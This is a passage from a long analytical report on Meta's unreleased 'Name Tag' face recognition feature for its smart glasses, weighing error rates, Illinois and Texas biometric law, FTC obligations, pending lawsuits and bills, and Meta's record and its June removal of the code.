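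### Fearing both right and wrong names

One day's use of the glasses could justify both the April signatories' fear of "more intensive and accurate surveillance" and their complaint that the technology is unreliable. Suppose a wearer sees 200 people in a day, 60 of them have accounts in the gallery of 100 million, and the software correctly names 95% of those 60. The wearer would get 57 correct names and, at the better error rate in the table, about 26 false candidates for the other 140 people. A stalker might need only one correct name, and an angry wearer could harass someone because of a wrong one.

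The same group can also face both problems. In the 2019 mugshot tests, Black people had a high rate of false matches but, along with white people, the lowest rate of missed matches. The software could therefore be good at recognising a Black woman whose picture is in the gallery, but also prone to giving her name to other Black women.

The complaint about errors is much weaker if the glasses compare faces only with those of the wearer's own contacts, and it will weaken for every version if accuracy keeps improving at its recent pace. The coalition would do better to base its case on what wearers could do when the glasses name people correctly.

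### What Meta would have to measure

Meta would need to publish error rates for the threshold it intends to use. The ACLU reported that Amazon's software had matched 28 members of Congress to other people's mugshots. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80%, although Amazon recommended 99% for police work. Wearers probably wouldn't be able to choose the threshold, and Meta might be tempted to set it low because glasses that rarely recognise anyone would seem broken.

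A useful test would film volunteers through the glasses at several distances, indoors and at night, while both they and the wearer were moving. To measure missed matches, testers could follow NIST's method of searching for people known to be in the gallery and counting how often the right entry fails to reach the threshold. They should report false matches separately by sex, age and ethnic background, and repeat the test with galleries of different sizes.

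False matches are rare, so the test would need many people. A group of 1,000 volunteers contains about 500,000 pairs. If the software confused one pair in 10,000, the testers would see about 50 errors, enough to reveal a serious problem in that group. If it confused one pair in a million, they would probably see one error or none, and would need a much larger group to measure the rate precisely.

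If the false match rate for the worst-served group stayed near one in a million in these conditions, the coalition should stop calling a contacts-only Name Tag unreliable. If the rate were closer to one in 10,000, a wearer with 500 contacts who mostly knew and met people from that group would get about ten wrong names a day, and Meta shouldn't release even the contacts-only version. A rate of one in a million would still be far too high for a version that searched public accounts.

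## Does the law already forbid it?

An American who objects to a stranger's glasses scanning her face in the street would get little help from ordinary privacy law, which mostly concerns recordings in private places. Even in California, where the constitution gives people a right to privacy, she would have to convince a court that she reasonably expected privacy where she was and that the invasion was serious. *SB 1130 (Reyes)* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, criticises the assumption that people give up their privacy by going out in public.

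Laws on biometric data suit her case better because they cover the faceprint as well as what the camera records. Illinois, Texas and Washington have separate biometric privacy laws, and several other states give this data special protection, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Glasses Create Biometric Gray Area for Privacy Enforcers* (2026).

### Illinois

Illinois has the strictest of these laws, the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008. Its definition of a biometric identifier includes fingerprints, voiceprints, iris scans and any "scan of hand or face geometry". The act exempts photographs, but courts have generally held that it covers faceprints made from them.

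Before a company obtains someone's faceprint, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release, which can be signed electronically. A company that holds faceprints must publish a schedule for destroying them, and can keep them for at most three years after its last dealings with the person.

People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose. They don't have to show any harm, as the Illinois radio station Cities 92.9 notes. The state's Supreme Court once let people claim for every scan, but in 2024 the legislature limited each person to one payment. If Name Tag scanned a million people in Illinois without permission, Meta could owe $1 billion at the lower rate and $5 billion at the higher.

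Read literally, BIPA would rule out Name Tag in Chicago, because Meta could not get a written release from everyone who walked past a wearer. Amazon took this risk seriously enough to leave out Illinois and Texas when it added face recognition to its Ring doorbells in 2025. People have also sued over features that do not name anyone. *Meta Collects Illinois Residents’ Facial Scans Via Augmented Reality Filters on Messenger* describes a proposed class action over filters that add masks and other effects to a caller's face.

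### Would Meta be collecting anything?

Bosworth wants the wearer's device to store and match the faces. Meta could therefore argue that it never collects a bystander's faceprint, because the wearer's phone creates the faceprint and Meta never receives it.

An Illinois appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Barnett v. Apple* (2022). The plaintiffs had unlocked their own devices with Face ID and Touch ID. The court held that Apple neither possessed nor collected their data, because the data stayed on devices the users controlled and the users had chosen to turn the features on. In *G.T. v. Samsung* (2024), a federal judge in Chicago dismissed a case about a photo app that groups pictures by face, partly for the same reason. That case is closer to Name Tag because phones hold pictures of people other than their owners.

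But in *Hazlitt v. Apple* (2020), another federal judge in Illinois let a claim about Apple's photo app go ahead. The plaintiffs alleged that the app made faceprints automatically, that users could not switch this off, and that Apple alone decided what the app kept. The judge reasoned that if this was true, Apple could be in possession of faceprints on phones it had already sold.

These rulings depend heavily on who controls the data, which is a problem for Meta. In the code that WIRED found, Meta had set up the gallery to receive updates from the company and had written the rule that saved unmatched faces. Wearers would choose to switch Name Tag on, much as the plaintiffs in *Barnett* chose to use Face ID, but the strangers around them would not. Meta would have a better case if wearers built their own galleries, could delete anything in them, and held the only key.

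Local storage would be a much weaker defence for the public-account version. Meta would presumably have to turn people's Instagram photographs into faceprints before sending them to anyone's phone, so it would need a written release from every Illinois resident in the gallery.

Another problem with the argument that Meta isn't collecting the faceprints is that its customers might be liable instead. If Meta isn't collecting them, the wearer might be, and BIPA applies to individuals as well as companies, with no general exception for personal use. Someone who wore the glasses to a party in Chicago with 50 other guests could in theory owe them a total of $50,000, though a court might well refuse to go that far.

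Meta could also argue that BIPA doesn't cover strangers whom the software fails to match. In 2022, a federal judge in California ruled that it would be unreasonable to make Facebook get consent from millions of non-users who appeared in photographs, according to *Non-Facebook Users Sue Meta Over Facial Data Privacy* in Today's General Counsel. An appeals court rejected that reasoning in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), holding that the law protects non-users too. Facebook had turned each face into a temporary string of numbers, compared it with users' faceprints and kept nothing if there was no match. The court still ruled for Meta because such a string could not identify anybody.

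Meta could rely on *Zellmer* if Name Tag deleted unmatched faceprints immediately, although courts in Illinois don't have to follow that ruling. The argument would be weaker for an app with a "pending" folder, because the most likely reason to keep a stranger's faceprint is to identify that person later.

### Texas

Texas's Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act covers any "record of hand or face geometry". A company must inform people and get their consent before it captures their biometric identifiers for a commercial purpose, though the consent need not be in writing. It must generally destroy the data within a year of no longer needing it. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation, but only the state's attorney general can sue.

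The law's "commercial purpose" requirement probably means that it doesn't cover someone wearing the glasses at a party, but Meta would find it hard to argue that it was exempt if a court found that the company, rather than the wearer, was capturing the faces. Texas has used the law against Meta before, and the case ended in a large settlement. Fortune (2022) reported that the state alleged in that suit that Meta had secretly run face recognition on all photographs uploaded to Instagram.

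A change to the statute that took effect in January 2026 could help Meta if it builds a gallery of faces from public accounts. Under the new wording, a company can't infer consent merely because someone's picture is on the internet, unless that person made the picture public. Meta might argue that a woman who posts selfies on a public Instagram account has agreed to a faceprint. That argument seems weak, since the law still requires the company to inform her first. The argument also would not cover people who walk past the camera.

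### The FTC order and EPIC's letters

The FTC order that Meta accepted in its 2019 privacy settlement also restricts what the company can do. The order forbids Meta from misrepresenting how well it protects personal information. Before Meta creates or uses face templates (faceprints) in ways that go materially beyond what it has told users, it must explain the new use clearly, outside its general privacy policy, and get their "affirmative express consent". It must also review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch and document its decisions.

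The clause on face templates protects "users", roughly people who have given Meta information to use its services. So it would help an Instagram user whom Meta wanted to put in the gallery, but not a passer-by without an account. In 2023 the FTC proposed making Meta disclose and get consent for "any future uses of facial recognition technology", according to Biometric Update. The commission presumably thought the existing clause was too narrow.

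In its February letter to the FTC, EPIC (2026) relies on the order's ban on misrepresentation. EPIC argues that a violation would be "impossible for Meta to avoid" once millions of easily hidden face recognition devices were in use. The argument is weak because Meta could comply with the ban by describing the feature accurately. The order's clause on face templates fits the feature better, but EPIC does not mention it.

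EPIC also argues that the feature would be an unfair and deceptive practice under the FTC Act. The FTC used that Act against Rite Aid, so it would not need a law specific to face recognition. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Bystanders could not avoid the scan, but the FTC would still have to weigh the injury against the benefits to wearers, including blind people, whom EPIC's letter does not mention.

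EPIC's claim about the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act is harder to assess. The Act mainly governs online services that are aimed at children or whose operators know they are dealing with a child, so it does not clearly cover a child who walks past someone wearing the glasses.

The letters to the states rely on state law. In its letter to Colorado's attorney general, EPIC (2026) cites the state's requirements for opt-in consent to use biometric data, its limits on unnecessary collection and its restrictions on profiling. The nine states that EPIC contacted all belong to a consortium of privacy regulators. They do not include Illinois, Texas or Washington, the three states with separate biometric laws. Texas's attorney general opened an investigation three months after EPIC wrote to the other states.

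### The senators' questions

Senators Markey, Merkley and Wyden focused on consent in their March letter to Zuckerberg, which Markey's office published. They asked how Meta would get "affirmative express consent" from every bystander, how it would tell people that the glasses might collect their biometric data, and whether bystanders could have the data deleted. They also asked whether the glasses would match faces to Facebook and Instagram profiles, what the wearer would then see, and whether Meta would keep faceprints in a central database.

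Other questions covered error rates for different groups, the use of faceprints to train AI, and sharing with law enforcement. One, which anticipated Bosworth's design, was how Meta would check that everyone included had consented if wearers could build their own libraries of faces.

Meta may have answered the senators privately, but it has answered few of these questions in public. It has denied building a central database. In June, more than two months after the senators' deadline, it would not say how long it would keep faceprints, and it has not explained how a bystander would consent.

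### Europe

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids using faceprints to identify people without their explicit consent or another narrow justification. It exempts purely personal activities, which might protect some wearers, but the exemption doesn't cover a company that supplies the means. The EU's AI Act bans live face recognition in public only for law enforcement. It also forbids companies to build face databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet, but Meta could reply that it already holds the pictures on Instagram. The Act classes remote face identification systems as high-risk, which means extra testing and documentation for their makers. The UK kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU but has no equivalent of the AI Act. According to Workplace Privacy Report, in the first British prosecution involving smart glasses, a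 man pleaded guilty to voyeurism after using a pair to film sex without the woman's consent. That case was about recording, and British courts have not yet decided how data protection law applies to a wearer who only looks up a name. Meta would find it much harder to launch Name Tag in the EU or the UK than in most American states.

### The Texas investigation

Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, announced an investigation of Meta's glasses in May 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Texas AG opens investigation into Meta glasses over privacy, biometric concerns*, his office is examining whether the glasses unlawfully record people, monitor bystanders or collect biometric information, and whether Meta deceives customers about how it uses their data. According to National Law Review, the state's biometric statute is an obvious basis for a case.

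Paxton sent Meta a civil investigative demand, a legally enforceable request for documents and answers. Unlike the senators, he could compel Meta to say how it planned to handle faceprints. He opened the investigation shortly before WIRED revealed the code in the companion app. The demand is not a finding that Meta broke the law. Paxton's term ends in January 2027, and if he has not sued or settled by then, his successor will decide what to do.

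### Lawsuits over footage from the glasses

Most of the private lawsuits are about what happens to recordings. They began in March 2026, after reports that contractors in Kenya were reviewing intimate footage from the glasses. According to LexisNexis, one suit alleges that Meta's advertising slogan "designed for privacy, controlled by you" contradicts a policy that allows human review. In another suit, filed in California, Peter Canady alleges that Meta and Luxottica of America broke federal and state wiretapping laws by secretly sharing users' videos (Bloomberg Law, *Meta, Luxottica Again Sued Over AI Smart Glasses Video Sharing*, 2026).

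The litigation grew in September. *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (MediaPost, 2026) describes further claims by users who say paid reviewers abroad saw sensitive footage of them. Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class* reports that dozens of consumers joined together in one case and added a proposed class of bystanders, who allege that Meta stored videos of them and used these to train AI without their consent. A 230-page complaint, possibly from the same case, combines wiretapping claims with the argument that the glasses are a defective product. Sellers (2026) notes in *New Meta smart glasses class action could test where privacy claims land* that insurers are cutting back cover for claims about data gathering.

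These are still allegations, and the litigation was at an early stage in September, when plaintiffs were adding new claims. The bystander class matters most for Name Tag. Its members never bought the glasses or accepted Meta's terms, and if a court lets them sue Meta over what a wearer's glasses captured, people whom Name Tag scanned could try to sue on the same basis. The wiretapping claims would be less useful to them, because wiretapping laws protect communications and a wearer who silently reads a name has not intercepted any.

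### The Illinois lawsuit over Name Tag

Francisco Alvarez of Illinois, Jeremy Wahl of California and a child of each filed a lawsuit directly about Name Tag in federal court in Illinois on 4 September. According to Sumsub's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged Biometric Data Collection* (2026), the complaint alleges that Meta used Facebook and Instagram photographs of users and non-users to train and test the feature. The plaintiffs also say that Meta's image generators retain facial information from their training photographs. They want damages and an order to stop these practices.

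The plaintiffs' law firm, Wexler Boley & Elgersma (2026), says in a press release that Name Tag could compare faces with biometric information "stored by Meta". According to Sumsub, an identity verification company, the complaint alleges that the comparison uses faceprints on the wearer's phone. Both descriptions could be right if Meta made those faceprints from its own photographs and then sent them to phones, but nobody has shown publicly that it did. The code that WIRED and Buchodi examined can turn a face into a faceprint, but it doesn't show whose pictures Meta used to train it.

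The allegation about training is a clever way round Meta's best defence, which is that the finished feature runs on a phone, because engineers would normally train such software on a company's own computers. Meta could answer, as in *Zellmer*, that any faceprints its software computed during training were temporary and not tied to a name, and a court would then need to know what Meta kept.

The proposed national class would include anyone in the United States whose picture has been uploaded to Facebook or Instagram since 4 September 2021. That date is five years before the filing, which matches the time limit for BIPA claims. As of September, the court had not certified any class, and Meta said it had not released the feature or made a final decision about it.

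### Bills on recording

State legislators have paid more attention to recording by the glasses than to face recognition. According to LexisNexis, at least ten states considered bills in early 2026 that mentioned AI glasses or smart glasses, and most of those bills were about schools.

| Bill | What it covers | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1130 | Recording | Vetoed on 30 September 2026 |
| Louisiana HB 410 | Recording conversations | In force since 1 August 2026 |
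| Utah HB 42 | Glasses in schools | Enacted |
| Pennsylvania H.B. 2603 | Recording lights; identification apparently added later | In the House in October; session ended in November |
| Massachusetts H.4746 | Personal data, including biometrics | Before legislators in April 2026 |

California's bill went furthest on recording. It would have required a prominent light, sound or other indicator on wearable recording devices from 2028, and made it a crime to disable one. It would also have banned recording people without their explicit consent in parts of a business where they reasonably expect privacy, such as a changing room. TechNet (2026), a trade association whose members include Meta, opposed the new criminal and civil liabilities.

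Governor Gavin Newsom agreed that invasive uses of the glasses "demand a legislative response" but objected that the bill could cover smartwatches and other everyday devices (Sataua, 2026, *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules*). He also noted that California already bans recording people without their consent in places generally considered private (Austin, 2026, *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses*). Both houses had passed the bill with more than the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, but overrides are rare and the legislative session ended in November.

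Newsom's signature on SB 1130 would have done little about Name Tag. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1130* (2026), excludes from its definition of "capture" temporary processing of sound or video that the device neither stores nor sends to another person. The definition would not have covered glasses that scanned a face, displayed a name and deleted the picture. Meta draws a similar distinction between recording and AI features when it decides whether to turn on the light. Consumer Reports, which had signed the Consumer Federation of America's letter against Name Tag, supported the bill but urged the committee to consider a separate law on face recognition.

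Legislators also weakened the bill's enforcement. According to the committee's July analysis, injured people would be able to sue for at least $5,000, but the final version ruled out private lawsuits over the new recording offences.

The Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 965* (2026) is narrower. It requires people wearing recording glasses to notify the other participants before recording or transcribing a direct conversation. It has many exceptions, including for the wearer's own home and for people in the background in public places, and anyone who sues has to prove actual damages. The law doesn't mention identification, but it might still affect one version of Bosworth's design. Glasses that listened for introductions and turned "I'm David" into text could be transcribing a conversation.

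### Bills on identification

Pennsylvania came closest to a rule aimed at Name Tag. In June, Representative Joe Ciresi introduced H.B. 2603, which would require smart glasses to have a visible recording indicator (Pennsylvania House Democrats, *Ciresi introduces bill requiring smart glasses to have visible indicator when recording*). The version summarised in Tech Newsday's *Pennsylvania bill would require smart glasses to display recording indicators* (2026) would also have banned tampering with the light and made shops explain the state's recording laws, but it contained nothing about faces. In October a House committee advanced what appears to be the same bill, which Sataua reports would now also prohibit devices from using a nonuser's biometric data to identify them.

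As Sataua describes it, this rule would stop the glasses from naming strangers, Facebook friends or people the wearer had met, unless the rule made an exception for consent. The bill almost certainly died when Pennsylvania's session ended in November. In late October, legislators were on course to pass fewer individual bills than in any session since at least 1973 (Gonzalez, 2026, *As Pennsylvania's Legislature Wraps Up Its Session, Many Bipartisan Bills Are Poised to Fail*).

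The Massachusetts bill is a general privacy bill, and the ACLU of Massachusetts says it would prohibit companies from collecting biometric data the way Name Tag would. The bill's effect on bystanders would depend on whether a wearer's request could justify scanning bystanders' faces. The ACLU was still campaigning for a state privacy law in July.

### What a court or legislature would have to decide

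A court may not be able to rule on the scanning of bystanders until Meta releases Name Tag, because nobody can yet claim to have been scanned by it. BIPA lets ordinary people sue, but even after a release, bystanders scanned silently would not know they had a reason to. If the app deleted unmatched faceprints immediately, it would also delete most of the evidence. A lawsuit would probably have to start with researchers examining the app, as they did with its code in June.

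The judge would then have to decide who collects a faceprint when Meta writes the software and a wearer runs it. A sensible test would be who can change what the phone keeps. If Meta could add faces to the gallery or change the retention period with an update, it would be odd to say that only the wearer was in control. If a court held that Meta was collecting the faceprints and that BIPA covers even momentary ones, Meta would have to switch the feature off in Illinois. A ruling for Meta on either point could make Bosworth's version viable there.

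Legislators could avoid the argument about collection by regulating the device's maker directly. Their hardest choice would be whether to ban the scan itself or only limit what the glasses do with the result. A ban on scanning anyone without consent would protect bystanders most, but it would also stop blind people's glasses from checking nearby faces for friends who had agreed to be recognized. A narrower law could forbid glasses to name a person or keep their faceprint without that person's consent. This would rule out the pending folder and a gallery of public accounts whose owners were never asked, but David could still let a wearer's glasses remember him.

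The narrower law would also need a way for people to enforce it. In Texas, enforcement depends on whether the attorney general takes an interest, whereas the Illinois approach strongly encourages lawyers to look for violations and companies to stay out of the state. The April coalition would probably still object to the narrower law, because it would let the glasses keep scanning strangers as long as they didn't store the data.

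## Meta's record and its response to the demands

Until a court or a legislature steps in, Meta alone decides whether to release Name Tag and with what limits. *Coalition Letter to Meta Regarding FRT Feature* (ACLU of Massachusetts, April 2026) says consumers have "no reason to trust Meta" with that decision.

The groups' main objection doesn't depend on Meta's record. If the technology itself is dangerous, the same feature would be just as bad in Apple's glasses. Meta's record matters more as an answer to Bosworth. His version of the feature protects strangers only if Meta keeps them out of the gallery and doesn't reverse that decision in a later update, and bystanders would have to trust the company on both.

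### Photo tagging and the settlements

Facebook used to suggest names for the people in its users' photos by comparing each face with the faceprints of people who had accounts. Users in Illinois sued, saying the company had never asked their permission to make the faceprints. A judge approved a $650 million settlement in February 2021. Texas sued a year later over the same system and settled for $1.4 billion in 2024.

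Those two sums make up the "over $2 billion" that the April signatories say Meta paid for misusing biometric data. The plaintiffs alleged misuse, and Meta settled both cases before a verdict, though the size of the payments suggests it thought it might lose.

The tagging system is the closest Meta has come to running a contacts-only Name Tag. Helping people label their friends is among the least harmful uses of face recognition, but the system cost Meta a lot of money because of how the company allegedly collected face data. Bosworth's version has the same weakness, because David tells the wearer his name but nobody asks him about the faceprint.

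Facebook closed the system in November 2021. Its announcement, which the April signatories quote, cited "growing societal concerns". The company said it wanted to find "the right balance", according to the New York Times article that the Oman Observer reprinted. Facebook also deleted more than a billion faceprints, as Digital Trends notes.

The signatories say Meta was "forced to abandon" the technology. EFF writes that Meta stopped only after facing legal and financial consequences. The dates partly support them, because the closure came about nine months after the Illinois settlement. But no court had ordered Facebook to close the system, and Texas had not yet sued.

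The deletion deserves more credit than either gives it. A billion faceprints with names attached would have given Name Tag a database to match faces against. Meta still has many of the photographs and its lawyers now know the relevant laws well, but it would have to compute the faceprints again.

Meta remained interested in recognising faces after the closure. Bosworth, who then ran its hardware division, said in 2021 that the company was "looking at" face recognition for its glasses, according to Gizmodo.

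### The loosened privacy review

In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion to settle the FTC's claims that it had violated users' privacy, partly through its face recognition software. The settlement requires the company to review every new or modified product, including the glasses, for privacy risks.

Meta relaxed those reviews in January 2025, according to an internal post that the Times saw. Privacy teams lost some of their influence over product releases, and the company limited how long a review could take. Employees who worked on the reviews asked whether Meta would still comply with the settlement. Andie Millan, a director of risk review in Reality Labs, the division that makes the glasses, told them she believed the changes would "push the bounds" of the settlement. "Mark wants to push on it a little bit," she said, referring to Zuckerberg. The Times obtained a recording of the meeting.

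The April signatories' claim that Meta "dismantled" the review process is too strong. The Times described weaker reviews with shorter deadlines, and Millan did not say that Meta would break the agreement. Her remark about Zuckerberg is also second-hand. But she knew the process from the inside and was talking to colleagues, so she had little reason to exaggerate.

In its statement to the Times, Meta promised "a thoughtful approach" to face recognition but did not address the privacy review, which one would expect to be a large part of such an approach. No public evidence connects the changes to Name Tag. However, in early 2025 Meta began discussing how to release the feature, which is one of its riskiest products, and at about the same time it gave its privacy staff less say.

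### The memo

The internal document about Name Tag, dated May 2025, also came from Reality Labs. It describes a plan to launch in "a dynamic political environment", when civil society groups that might attack Meta "would have their resources focused on other concerns". The April signatories call this "vile behavior" and accuse Meta of taking advantage of rising authoritarianism.

The quoted passage may not reflect Zuckerberg's view. It does not mention authoritarianism, and it could be the work of one team whose superiors never approved the idea. Companies also often release bad news when they hope nobody is paying attention.

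The document is still damaging. Bystanders aren't Meta's customers, so they can't punish it by returning the glasses, and few of them would know that anything had happened. Civil society groups are among the few organisations likely to object on their behalf. Meta's staff expected those objections and, in the passage the Times quoted, planned to avoid them rather than answer them. The prediction in the document also begins with "We will launch", which is hard to reconcile with Meta's statement nine months later that it was still thinking through its options.

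Meta's public response was that statement, which neither defended nor disowned the passage about timing. The plan backfired because the leaked document gave the groups a strong reason to focus their resources on Meta.

### Contractors in Kenya

In early 2026 Swedish journalists reported that contractors in Kenya had viewed intimate footage from the glasses, and lawsuits followed in March. The March signatories complained that moderators and data labellers could see what wearers record. The April signatories did not mention this, though it supports their case better than some of what they included.

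Meta's policy allows human review of some of the material, so the company can say it disclosed the practice. But a wearer might well have read the advertising slogan about privacy that one of the lawsuits quotes and not the policy, and people who appeared in the footage may have read neither.

The reports are less directly relevant to Name Tag than they might seem, because contractors would not see the pictures if phones did all the matching and kept the pictures. But engineers usually improve such software by examining its mistakes, and somebody has to look at a picture to decide that the software gave the wrong name. Meta has not explained how it would find these mistakes without sending pictures of bystanders to reviewers.

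Techsponential's *Meta Connect 2026* (2026), a market analysis, recommends that Meta fully explain its systems and prevent its staff and contractors from viewing captured footage. It also suggests that Meta could treat pictures taken for the assistant as data that no human can view, though that wouldn't work for photos and videos wearers want to keep.

### What counts in Meta's favour

Besides closing the tagging system, Meta left face recognition out of its first Ray-Ban glasses, partly because of ethical concerns. Its messaging service WhatsApp has encrypted conversations by default for a decade, so that only the participants can read them. Techsponential cites WhatsApp as a Meta product that people do trust. The encryption limits what Meta can read, and a promise about Name Tag would be more convincing if Meta accepted a similar limit.

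Name Tag had not launched when the Times described it in February, or when WIRED found its code in June. Nobody has shown that the feature ever named a stranger for an ordinary customer. By February, Meta had been discussing the feature for about a year, Zuckerberg was in favour of it, and sales of the glasses were growing fast. If Meta had cared nothing about the risks, it could probably have released something by then.

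This restraint is real, but according to the Times, Meta was discussing how to release the feature, not whether to. The rest of the record suggests Meta holds back when a product looks legally or politically risky. That would offer some reassurance to bystanders in Chicago, but less to people in states with weak privacy laws.

### The code and the denials

Meta told the Times in February that it was "still thinking through options". By then the companion app already contained the core components of Name Tag, as WIRED revealed on 4 June.

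The February statement is defensible, because developers often ship unfinished code that they have switched off, and a company can build a feature without deciding to release it. But the statement did not indicate how far the work had gone. The two coalitions wrote to Meta believing they were objecting to a plan, when much of the software was already on people's phones.

After WIRED's article, Andy Stone, Meta's vice-president of communications, said Meta had been unable to explain how the system worked because "the feature does not exist". In posts on X quoted by Futurism, he complained that WIRED waited until the fourth paragraph to say that the feature was "not enabled" and until the sixteenth to say that Meta was only exploring it. He called the article "advocacy-driven click bait", and Bosworth called it "absolutely dishonest".

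Stone had a small point, since someone who read only the headline, about face recognition code on millions of phones, could easily have thought the glasses were already identifying people. But WIRED answered that it had described the system as "unreleased" in its first full sentence. The magazine asked Meta what was misleading or dishonest about the reporting and got no answer.

Meta's denial was true only in the sense that customers could not use Name Tag. It was a poor reason for refusing to answer questions, because WIRED had asked about things that did exist, such as how long the app would keep pictures of people it failed to recognise.

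On Friday 5 June, Meta released a version of the app without the face recognition software, the "Person recognized" alert or the folder for unrecognised faces. The previous day's version still had several code libraries named for face recognition. On Monday, Stone told WIRED that Meta had nothing new to add. He later said that the feature was purely exploratory and that "No final decision has been made on what to do here, if anything." Meta did not say why it had removed the code, or whether it had planned to do so before the article appeared.

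Meta's conduct over a few days in June is the best evidence for distrusting it on Name Tag, and neither coalition had this evidence when it wrote. Two senior executives attacked an article about Name Tag without identifying a factual error in it, and the company then deleted the software that the article described. The settlements are weaker evidence because they concern an older product, and the memo is weaker because it may not reflect what the company's leaders thought.

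EFF claimed a win on the Monday. In *VICTORY*, Quintin and Alajaji (2026) credit "public outcry" in their headline and write that Meta had "acquiesced in demands to reverse course". They add that Meta's ambitions for face recognition "probably aren't going away" and that the company would not say what it had done with any data from internal tests.

Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts was less pleased, telling WIRED that removing the code didn't undo the decision to ship it. Meta gave up very little by removing it, since the company presumably kept a copy and could restore it in another update.

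### From July to September

A month after the denials, Bosworth described on a podcast how the glasses might recognise people the wearer had met. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* that Bosworth said Meta was exploring several uses, including one for visually impaired people. WIRED had asked Meta in June whether it was building Name Tag for blind users and had received no reply.

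On 13 August a patent office published Meta's application for a system that recognises people and makes a highlight reel of the wearer's evening, 404 Media reported the next day.

The patent application probably dates from early 2025, before either letter and even before the memo, since patent offices normally publish an application about 18 months after the first filing. It therefore doesn't prove that Meta had changed nothing after June, but it suggests what Meta's engineers were considering in early 2025. It covers filming and identification together, which goes beyond Bosworth's modest talk of remembering names, though Meta may never build it.

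In September, Alex Himel, who runs Meta's wearables business, said face recognition was not something the company was looking to do "right now". This is Meta's clearest public statement on the subject since the removal, but it does not rule out adding face recognition later.

Meta held its annual Connect conference on 23 September. *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) describes new glasses, hearing assistance and a virtual reality headset, but no face recognition. Zuckerberg told the audience that the way to a safe future was to distribute AI widely, with "the right checks and balances". He had already argued that individual AI companies can and should make sure their own technology is safe. The two coalitions plainly don't accept that argument when it comes to Meta and face recognition.

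One of the new products, Ray-Ban Meta Audio, has no camera. It starts at $349, and TechSpot's *Meta's new smart glasses skip the cameras* (2026) links it to the privacy backlash. Without a camera, the glasses can't scan faces for Name Tag, but people nearby need to recognize the model to know that.

Meta deserves little credit for the camera-free glasses as a response to the campaign. According to Techsponential, the company started work on them well before the backlash, apparently to make its glasses lighter and cheaper. They cost more than Meta's cheapest glasses with a camera. On the same day, Meta also put a third generation of its camera glasses on sale, from $449, and announced that its smart glasses would reach more countries, including Turkey and the Philippines. The camera-free model gives buyers another choice, but bystanders still have no say in whether the people around them wear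 glasses with cameras.

### The six demands in December 2026

Meta has not publicly accepted any of the April coalition's demands, and no written reply to the letter has become public.

| Demand (summarised) | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Release no face recognition on any wearable | Not released, but Meta has made no promise for the future |
| Disclose known cases of stalking, harassment and violence | No disclosure known; Meta has spoken only of "small numbers" of users who misuse its products |
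| Disclose discussions with law enforcement agencies | None known |
| Disclose internal plans to engage with those agencies | None known |
| Commit to consulting civil society, affected communities and independent experts | No commitment known |
| Stop opposing laws that require consent for biometric data | No commitment known |

"None known" does not mean that Meta refused. The company could have briefed some of the groups privately or published something that reporters overlooked. But if it had met one of these demands, it would have had good reason to publicize that.

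The coalition has, in practice, most of what it sought in its first demand, since Meta doesn't sell glasses that identify people by name. But Meta hasn't made the commitment the coalition asked for, and Stone's "no final decision" and Himel's "right now" both leave the company free to release Name Tag next year.

The demand for incident reports would be among the easiest to meet. Meta has already counted the glasses whose recording lights people tampered with, so it can evidently collect and publish figures on misuse. It may worry that a list of stalking cases would help people suing it, which is a real drawback for Meta but also a reason outsiders would want the list.

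The only relevant denial about law enforcement came from CBP, which said it had no arrangement with Meta. Meta tested software from Rank One, a company that sells mainly to governments, but buying from a police supplier doesn't show that Meta talked to the police. The coalition's questions about ICE remain open.

Meta has consulted at least one outside organisation, Be My Eyes. But Be My Eyes is a business partner of Meta, so the talks were not the independent consultation the coalition asked for. They also included no one representing the people whom wearers would scan.

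The last demand is the hardest to check, because companies often lobby through trade associations such as TechNet. TechNet's opposition to California's recording bill is only indirect evidence of what Meta would do about a law on consent for faceprints. A consumer privacy bill in Massachusetts is a better test. The state's House of Representatives passed it unanimously around the start of June, according to Crockford, who wants other states to let aggrieved users sue as well. Meta could meet the demand there by saying that it does not oppose the bill's rules on biometric data.

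### Why Meta removed the code

EFF has claimed victory. The groups' letters, WIRED's article and the threat of lawsuits could all have contributed to the outcome, but Meta has not said which did.

Judging by the dates, WIRED's article is more likely than the letters to have prompted the removal. Meta kept the code in its app for 66 days after the March letter and 53 days after the April letter, and in May it was still working on the text that users would see. It removed nearly everything one day after the article was published.

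A rough calculation shows how much weight that coincidence can bear. Suppose Meta had already decided to remove the code at some point in the next six months, and that it updated the app weekly. The chance of the removal landing in the first update after the article would be 1 in 26, or about 4%. If the article prompted the removal, the chance of its happening that quickly might be 50%. Someone who started out thinking the two explanations equally likely should then be about 93% confident that the article was the trigger:

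0.5 / (0.5 + 1/26) ≈ 0.93

The inputs are guesses, but even if the article had only a 20% chance of producing such a quick removal, the answer would be about 84%. WIRED had also sent Meta ten questions before publishing, so the company may have started preparing the update before the article appeared, but the reporting would still be the cause.

The letters probably had a small effect on the removal. By June Meta knew that about 125 organisations and individuals publicly opposed the feature and would gladly talk to reporters, which must have made WIRED's article more threatening. But without the letters, the Times would still have made Name Tag notorious in February, and Meta would probably have reacted to WIRED much the same way. EFF deserves more credit for helping WIRED than for signing. Its researcher Cooper Quintin checked key parts of WIRED's analysis, which made the findings much harder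 for Meta to dismiss.

Legal risk doesn't explain the timing well. The Illinois law was 18 years old, and Meta had already paid $650 million under that law when it put the code in the app. The Texas investigation, opened in May, was new and could have made Meta's lawyers nervous. But dormant code that has scanned no customers creates little liability, and deleting it from the app could not remove it from the computers of people who had already downloaded it. The deletion also did not prevent the lawsuit over Name Tag in September.

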